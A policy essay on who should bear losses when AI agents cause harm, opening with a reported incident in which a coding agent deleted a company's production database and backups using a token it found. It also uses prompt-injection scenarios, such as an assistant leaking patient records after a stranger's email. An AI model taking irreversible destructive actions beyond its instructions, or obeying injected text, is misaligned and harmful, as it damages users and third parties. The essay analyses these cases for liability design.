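In April 2026, a coding agent used by a small company called PocketOS destroyed the company's main database, with no attacker involved. PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses. Its founder described the events the next day, and Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the customer's side.

The agent was part of the programming tool Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On Friday 24 April, it was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When a login credential did not match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider, Railway. This required a token, which works like a password for software, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses. The volume held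 the live database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

The backups on the same volume disappeared too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that no longer had their bookings. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

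Four companies had a chance to prevent the loss or reduce it.

| Company | What it controlled | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model | It produced a deletion command that nobody had requested |
| Cursor | The tool that ran the command | Its advertised safeguards did not stop the command |
| Railway | The token's powers and the deletion process | One request deleted the data with no confirmation |
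| PocketOS | The agent's surroundings and its own backups | The agent could read a powerful token, and no recent separate backup existed |

PocketOS had written rules against destructive actions, and the agent later produced a "confession" listing the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume, because a model asked to explain itself will generate a plausible explanation. But the incident shows how little protection a written rule gives. Brinsa observes that the agent broke its instructions but never exceeded its access. If the clinic could have blocked the transfer, it is unlikely to get much credit in court for telling its assistant never to send out patient records.

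Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers and that nothing had warned him of this. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single project or environment, but admits that the process did not make the right choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have protected the live database. But if PocketOS needed to manage the live system's web addresses, a token limited only by project or environment might still have allowed deletion there, so Crane's complaint has some merit even if Railway's account is correct.

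Railway's mistake seems the easiest to correct. Its dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions requested by software took effect at once. Within days, Railway extended the delay to those requests. It was promoting its platform for use with AI agents, so it had reason to expect that an agent would request a deletion. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) reports that Crane himself blamed the surrounding systems more than the model.

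PocketOS still bears some responsibility to its customers. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deleted its backups, and a software company should keep a recent copy somewhere else. This is a legal duty for personal data in the EU, because the security measures in Article 32 of the GDPR include the ability to restore data promptly after an incident, and accidental loss counts as a breach. A daily backup elsewhere would not have kept the system running that Saturday, but it would have reduced the missing bookings from three months' worth to one day's.

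A claim is simpler in one respect when there is no attacker. None of the four companies can argue that a criminal's act relieved it of liability, so a court would have to compare what each did.

### What a private user can fairly be asked to do

Crane runs a software company and misjudged what his token could do. A private user who clicks "allow" when an agent asks for access to an email account is likely to understand less. It is only fair to expect users to choose what they connect if the screen makes the consequences clear. Most adults can make that choice when the screen reads "This agent can read all your mail and send messages as you", but not when it shows a list of technical permissions.

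Deployers can also expect users to heed a specific warning. Suppose a home user's agent pays a criminal $3,000. The agent had offered a $200 spending limit and explained that hidden text on a web page could trigger payments, but the user removed the limit anyway. $2,800 of the loss depended on that choice, and a court could reasonably reduce the user's compensation for that part. The user would have lost the first $200 even with the limit in place, so removing the limit is no reason to reduce compensation for that amount.

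Users have only a modest duty to install updates, and often none, because vendors usually repair online assistants on their own servers, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. Updates matter more for agents and browsers that run on the user's computer. The preamble to the EU's product liability directive gives negligently failing to install an update as an example of a victim's own fault. Faulting the victim is reasonable if the vendor offered a working update and explained that it fixed a security problem, but much less so if the update arrived the day before the attack.

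Prompt reporting is the easiest duty to justify, because it takes little skill and can stop further losses. Regulation E already makes it a consumer's main duty after an unauthorised payment. But people can report only what they know about, so an agent that pays bills silently should at least notify its user after each payment, and the time for reporting should not start until it has sent a notice that an ordinary person would understand.

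A user's choices can also expose people who had no say in them. The Irish regulator points out that someone who emails a friend may have no idea that the friend's agent reads the message. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity, so the friend usually has no duty under it to protect the sender. This is another reason to rely on the vendor's design for that protection, since neither the sender nor the regulator can check every household's settings.

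### Employees and consumers

The clinic's receptionist did not choose the assistant and probably cannot change what it can access. The receptionist might be fired for refusing to use it. The clinic can fairly expect its staff to follow clear rules, such as phoning a supplier before confirming a new account, and to report anything strange. It should not expect them to make up for access settings that a manager chose. If a receptionist approves a bad request by honest mistake, the clinic is normally liable to outsiders, and disciplining the receptionist would not narrow the assistant's access.

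A consumer chooses the agent, and may have picked it because it was supposed to act without asking. That makes the consumer something like a small deployer, who can fairly be held to choices they understood. But a consumer has no security staff, cannot negotiate with the vendor, and usually accepts the default settings. Leaving a default unchanged is weak evidence of carelessness when the vendor selected it and knew that most customers would keep it.

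The hardest case is an employee who connects a personal agent to the clinic's mailbox to save time. If the clinic clearly forbade this, the employee is at fault in a way the receptionist was not. The clinic would still have to explain to its patients why an outside program could log in, because HIPAA makes it responsible for deciding which software can open their records.

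## The policy options compared

The clinic, its assistant's vendor and the maker of the underlying model could each have made the leak less likely. One theory of accident law, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made famous, would put the loss on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm for the least money. People take more precautions when they would have to pay for the harm, so the law should give that incentive to the party whose precautions cost the least.

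### Finding the least-cost avoider

In the earlier example, each of a vendor's 10,000 clinics has a 0.5% yearly chance of a leak and an expected loss of $2,000 a year. The vendor's fix halves the risk for $500 per clinic. Suppose a clinic can also buy access controls for $1,500 a year, which prevent 60% of the loss, or give its 60 staff an hour's training for $2,400. The training prevents none of the loss, because nobody sees the email before the agent acts.

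At this level of risk, the controls are not worth their $1,500 cost, because they would save $1,200 a year without the vendor's fix and $600 with it. If the yearly chance of a loss is 2%, the expected loss is $8,000, or $4,000 after the fix. The controls would then save $2,400 on top of the fix, which is more than they cost. The table adds the cost of precautions to the expected loss for one clinic.

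| Precautions | Total yearly cost at 0.5% risk | Total yearly cost at 2% risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Staff training only | $4,400 | $10,400 |
| Access controls only | $2,300 | $4,700 |
| Vendor's fix only | $1,500 | $4,500 |
| Vendor's fix and access controls | $2,400 | $3,600 |

Once the vendor has installed its fix, the controls are worth their cost only if the risk is at least 1.25% a year. Nobody knows whether a real clinic's risk is above or below that level, so a court looking for the least-cost avoider would have to guess.

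Making a single party liable can also be a mistake. At 2%, the cheapest result requires both the vendor and the clinic to act. If the vendor had to pay for every leak, the clinic would have no reason to buy controls, and the total cost would be $4,500 instead of $3,600. If the clinic had to pay for every leak, the vendor might skip the fix, unless customers could recognise a safer product and would pay more for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell to argue that when several parties can reduce a harm, any party the law spares will invest too little in preventing it.

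The theory also assumes that the chosen party can pay. Suppose the danger is a single email that hits every clinic at once, which has a 0.5% chance of happening each year and would cost $4 billion. The $5 million fix would still prevent losses of twice its cost on average. But a vendor with $50 million in assets cannot lose more than $50 million, so the fix would save it only about $125,000 a year. Making this vendor liable would give it little financial reason to install the fix.

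### Seven ways to divide the loss

The options below assume that the police never find the criminal.

| Option | Who pays first | What the claimant must prove | Who gains a reason to prevent harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present contracts and case law | Usually the clinic; for a bad payment, the consumer or the bank | Carelessness or a defect; for a payment, that it was unauthorised | Mainly deployers |
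| Vendor negligence with a safe harbour | The vendor, if it fell short of stated practices | The shortfall, and that it caused the loss | Vendors up to the standard, deployers beyond it |
| Strict vendor liability | The vendor | That the agent, or a defect in it, caused the loss | Vendors |
| Deployer liability with a claim back | The deployer | That the deployer's agent caused the loss | Deployers, and vendors if the claim back works |
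| Reimbursement of users | The bank or payment firm | That a criminal caused the payment; the firm must prove gross negligence | Banks and payment firms |
| Mandatory confirmation | Depends on the liability rule | That the agent acted without the required confirmation | Vendors, who must build it |
| Compulsory insurance or a fund | The insurer or the fund | For insurance, that the insured party is liable; for a fund, perhaps only the loss and its cause | Insurers, and customers if premiums reflect risk |

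### Leaving the law as it is

Under present contracts, the clinic could usually recover no more of its $400,000 loss than the vendor's liability cap, which was $12,000 in the earlier example, and would bear the rest itself. If a consumer's agent paid a criminal $3,000, the consumer's chance of recovering the money would depend on whether the payment counted as authorised, which is unsettled.

There is still a respectable case for waiting to legislate. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Judges can correct a bad rule one case at a time, whereas a bad statute may last for decades. But judges can develop the law only in cases that reach them, and a liability cap makes most customers'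 claims too small to be worth bringing. Ohm himself urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

Juries are another source of uncertainty. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two invented cases each. Participants divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

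About 36% of participants had blamed the AI in at least one case, in 97 answers in total. When the AI was removed, the victim or the user took on some of its share in 71 of those answers. Much of this could be rescaling, since removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers. One participant first gave the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, the deployer's share fell to 30% and the victim's rose to 25%, so the victim would recover $15,000 less on a $100,000 loss.

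The participants were paid volunteers who read a paragraph about each case and never discussed it with other jurors. The study also had no group that divided the fault twice with the AI included both times, so some of the shifts may be ordinary inconsistency in people's answers. But the results give reason to doubt that a law like California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming the machine, will always move the machine's share of the blame to the company that deployed it.

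### Making the vendor pay

The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy and Dempsey both proposed a safe harbour for careful vendors. In the clinic example, if the safe harbour required the $500 fix, the vendor would install it, and the clinic would then buy access controls only if its own risk justified them. This gives the lowest total cost at both levels of risk.

The required practices would soon go out of date, though, so a vendor could meet last year's standard while leaving open a route that experts now know about. Regulators could reduce this problem by making each safe harbour expire after a year and denying it to vendors that knowingly ignored a dangerous flaw. Consumers would gain less than clinics, since the remaining losses would fall on people with nobody to set up controls for them.

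The conditions a vendor must meet to get the protection also matter. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill to shield AI developers from some civil lawsuits if they published their models' design specifications (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability*, 2025). Publishing specifications might help a buyer choose between products, but it would not stop an assistant from mailing out patient records.

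Strict liability avoids the dispute over whether practices were reasonable, although a product liability claim still requires proof of a defect. At a 0.5% risk, the fix and the remaining losses would cost $1,500 per clinic. The vendor would pass this on, raising a $12,000 subscription to $13,500.

Economists worry that clinics would stop taking precautions if somebody else paid for every leak. The vendor can partly solve this through its prices. At a 2% risk, a clinic's access controls save the vendor $2,400 and cost the clinic $1,500, so a $2,000 discount for clinics that use them leaves both better off. The vendor has to be able to check the settings, and it usually can when the assistant runs on the vendor's servers. A court could also reduce what a careless clinic recovers.

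The political objection is that liability would slow American companies down. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that it would set back American AI and the economy, and several Republicans at the September hearing stressed competition with China. Supporters such as the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) reply that strong product liability makes companies consider safety while designing a product. Another possible reply, based on the clinic figures, is that if a vendor cannot make money once it pays for the harm its product causes, its customers and their patients have been subsidising it. This reply is less convincing when a product also brings wide benefits that its vendor cannot charge for.

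Strict vendor liability suits consumers better than it suits clinics. A clinic can decide which records its assistant may open, but most consumers use whatever settings the vendor chose.

### Making the deployer pay first

A patient whose records leak knows the clinic but may never have heard of the vendor. Under this option, the clinic would compensate the patient and then try to recover the money from the vendor. Schneier supports the first half of this rule by comparing AI agents with human staff. Nguyen and colleagues point out that under US law, an employer takes on an employee's entire share of the fault.

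The weak point is the clinic's claim against the vendor for reimbursement. If the clinic paid patients $400,000 and the contract capped the vendor's liability at $12,000, the vendor would have little reason to improve its product. A legislature could solve this by making such caps unenforceable when the claim is for harm to people outside the contract. Vendors would object that they agreed to a price based on the cap, but that complaint is fair only for contracts signed before the law changed.

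The clinic might also go bankrupt. Suppose a patient loses $20,000 and a jury finds the clinic 60% responsible and the vendor 40%. If each owes only its own share and the clinic can't pay, the patient collects $8,000 from the vendor. Under joint and several liability, a claimant can collect the full amount from any liable defendant, so the vendor would pay all $20,000 and bear the risk that the clinic cannot repay its part. California already applies this rule to economic losses. Nguyen and colleagues would extend it to anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. That would protect victims when jurors shift blame to a user with no money. Victims would still lose any share of the blame that jurors shift to them, because courts subtract that share first.

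The rule would need an exception for households. A consumer who sets up a personal agent is in some sense its deployer, but would be a poor choice to pay for a stranger's attack. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests a more suitable division, in which the agent's provider is responsible for actions outside the user's instructions and for missing logs, and the account holder is responsible for deliberate misuse or for knowingly overriding required warnings. A consumer whose agent was hijacked would then normally owe nothing.

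### Refunding users and making agents ask

Banks could refund users whose agents pay criminals, unless the user was grossly negligent. Britain's scheme for authorised payment fraud is the obvious model, and there was little sign in its first 18 months that refunds made people careless. For the consumer who lost $3,000, this is the quickest of the seven remedies, because nobody has to prove how the agent failed. It would not help the clinic's patients, because a refund cannot undo the leak of their records.

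Banks could fairly object that they did not build the agent and cannot see the page that fooled it, but they can see the account that receives the money. The law could also let them recover part of each refund from a vendor whose product was defective. Otherwise banks would pay for security failures that only vendors can correct. Schneier raises the same issue when he asks why anyone would trust the shopping agents that Visa and OpenAI have announced if Visa will not take responsibility for an unwanted purchase.

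A mandatory confirmation rule would require an agent to get a person's approval before a serious act, such as paying a new account. European payment law already requires something similar for many online payments. The rule's value depends on how often people refuse bad requests.

Suppose the clinic has a 1% chance each year of receiving a false $90,000 invoice that its assistant would pay, an expected loss of $900. Answering two prompts a day takes about four hours a year, or $170 of staff time. If employees refused 76% of bad requests, as Hossain's volunteers did when the screen showed the consequence, the prompts would prevent $684 in expected losses a year. If they refused only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the prompts would prevent $122, less than the cost of the staff time.

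A confirmation rule could also make the user a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over. Legislators could prevent this by letting a mistaken approval reduce the user's compensation only if the confirmation screen clearly showed what was about to happen. The confirmation rule still would not stop a leak that triggers no prompt.

### Bills in Congress

The most developed American proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced on 29 September 2025. Its sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, argues that AI companies often prioritize getting to market over safety. The bill would treat AI systems as products and allow claims against developers for careless design, inadequate warnings,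 a broken express promise, or a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold. According to PolicyRisk, claimants would have to prove that one of these caused their harm, although a court could infer a defect from some incidents.

The bill would restrict unconscionable liability waivers, the change a clinic with a $12,000 cap would most want. But the National Law Review lists only individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general as able to sue, so the patients might have a claim when the clinic did not. Deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes, and could ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the developer was available and solvent. A clinic that connected its assistant to every record might have done neither of these things. It would then escape the lawsuit and have less reason to buy access controls.

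The bill would also cover harm from before it became law if the victim sued afterwards, which raises questions of fairness. It would override state law only where the two conflict, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains. Two more senators, Peter Welch and Angus King, signed on in March 2026, but PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still lists the bill as introduced. It will expire if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

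Hawley's newer plan, which he promoted at the hearing on 30 September 2026, responds to that summer's hacking by AI agents. It would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and clarify that criminal hacking penalties apply to both. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced the plan as a bill.

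Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than carelessness. A vendor that tested its assistant for prompt injection and added some defences would probably not be reckless, so the bill might do little for a clinic. Criminal penalties have a similar limitation. Ohm told the senators that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote for human offenders.

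In October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which comes closer to the patients' problem. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) had reported in September that negotiators were discussing a duty of care aimed at similar dangers. Such a duty would probably not cover a $400,000 leak, which is serious for one clinic but not catastrophic in this sense.

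### Attempts to override state law

American liability law comes mostly from the states, so a federal law that displaced it could matter more to the clinic than any new right to sue. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes several ways the Trump administration has tried to restrain state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a conflicting state law, such as Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC replies that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws. By late November no court had settled the question, and Colorado had replaced its law with a weaker one.

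Congress has the power to override state AI laws. A draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden some of them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect generally applicable law or rules for deployers and users. In November Trahan proposed that states also be allowed to keep any law more protective than the federal one. The Senate negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

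An ordinary negligence claim against the clinic's vendor would survive the FRONTIER Act because negligence is generally applicable law. AB 316 applies only to AI, but it would probably survive too, because it limits what a defendant can argue in court and does not concern any of the three areas. The act would be more likely to preempt a state law requiring developers to report attacks on their agents. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks this could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws.

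The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people sue over careless use of AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that a defendant's carelessness caused what the AI did. The Commission dropped the proposal in early 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU's new product liability directive gives similar help with proof, but not to a patient suing a clinic for carelessness.

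### What insurers cover now

Most insurance policies don't mention AI, so they may cover an agent's mistakes without the insurer having priced the risk. Insurers are now correcting this in different ways for different kinds of policy.

General liability insurance pays when outsiders sue a business. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording in the US, has produced three optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) explains that the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which can include publishing private information. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to claims over a company's products and finished work. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues,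 2026) reports that US regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms insurers have filed. The standard definition of generative AI covers any machine-learning system that can create text, so it includes an assistant that summarises mail.

Cyber insurance, which pays for investigations and recovery after an attack, has changed less. Insurers are mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Cases are difficult when there is no attacker and an agent does damage using access the company deliberately gave it. The clinic is better placed to claim because a criminal sent the email, whereas PocketOS would have had more trouble because its coding agent deleted a database by itself.

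The lawyer Erin Kenneally is gloomier, saying in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that many companies have lost cover for AI without buying a replacement. Her new company sells underwriters the evidence they need to price AI risks, so she has a financial interest in this gap. But her account and the cyber insurers' reassurances can both be true, because a business can keep its cyber cover and still lose the part of its liability policy that would have paid its patients.

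Some insurers sell dedicated AI cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a policy from Armilla with a $25 million limit, one from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) with a $50 million limit that depends on an audit, and a product for small businesses that Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched in March 2026. These limits are ample for a single clinic. But the clinic should read the exclusions, because Trout, who works for AIUC, and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, which could hit thousands of customers at once. An insurer could argue that obeying a stranger's email is such a failure.

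### Compulsory insurance or a fund

A law could require vendors or deployers to carry insurance, as most countries require of drivers. *Delegation Rights* suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to buy insurance or post a bond before operating. Victims would then have someone able to pay, and the insurer would have a reason to check the agent's settings. Trout and colleagues want underwriters to ask, for example, whether the person in charge of an agent can explain the "Rule of 2" that Spain's regulator recommends. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes basing premiums on records of what each agent does.

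Insurers have improved safety before. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical products. Its standards were voluntary at first, but building codes later adopted many of them. One of these standards became part of the US electrical code in 1999, and home fires involving electrical failure kept falling, from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Other changes in homes and wiring may explain some of this. AI products also change far faster than electrical ones, as Trout and colleagues acknowledge.

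Insurance works much less well for an attack that hits everyone at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business use. In the earlier example, a vendor with $50 million in assets faced a small chance of causing $4 billion in losses. With an added $50 million policy, the yearly savings from the $5 million fix would rise to only $250,000. The fix would pay for itself only if the vendor and its insurer could together cover $2 billion in losses.

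A public fund has the same problem. If each of the 10,000 clinics paid $1,000 a year, the fund would take 400 years to collect $4 billion. Governments could back the fund, as the US government backed terrorism insurance after the attacks of September 2001, and Trout and colleagues expect AI catastrophes to need something similar. Taxpayers would then bear part of the risk, so the government should ask vendors for something in return. A flat contribution would compensate victims but give no one a reason to be careful, so vendors whose agents fail more security tests could, for example, contribute more.

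### Logs and incident reports

Almost every option depends on finding out what the agent did. An insurer that excludes failures of the underlying model must distinguish them from mistakes in the clinic's settings, which Trout and colleagues think is often impossible without proper logs. A court dividing fault between the vendor and the clinic has the same difficulty.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends logging all the inputs and outputs of each component, including filters and any additional models. The clinic's log would include the stranger's email as the model received it, every record the assistant opened, and every address it contacted. It should also show which model handled the request, since vendors sometimes pass a request to an older one. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains that the agent has to record this as it works because text that manipulates an agent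 may be gone after the attack.

Such logs contain the same private information that the clinic is trying to protect, so they are also a target for theft. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests giving most readers of an incident report a redacted version and reserving fuller logs for investigators. The clinic could also store the logs where the assistant cannot read them.

Incident reports matter because one clinic sees only one strange email. If vendors and deployers had to report attacks, someone could notice that the same message had fooled 40 assistants in a week. According to Rep. Lieu's office, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and to preserve forensic records. Trout and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of severe incidents, as well as a voluntary, anonymous database modelled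 on the one NASA runs for aviation.

Companies worry that their reports will help people sue them, which could discourage them from reporting. Anonymity solves much of this problem for near misses, where nobody has suffered a loss. After a loss, the victims need the evidence, so a company should not be able to keep its logs from a court by attaching them to a confidential report.

The law also has to set how long companies must keep logs. *Beyond Predictable Paths* describes a legal minimum of six months, while victims in the EU normally have three years to bring a product liability claim once they know what happened. A patient who discovers the leak a year later might find that the vendor has deleted the only record of it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* would extend the period when an incident needs investigation, but that does not help if nobody has noticed the leak. The paper also suggests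 keeping logs longer from the start where incidents are likely or could be severe. Both conditions apply to an agent that reads strangers' email and can open medical records.
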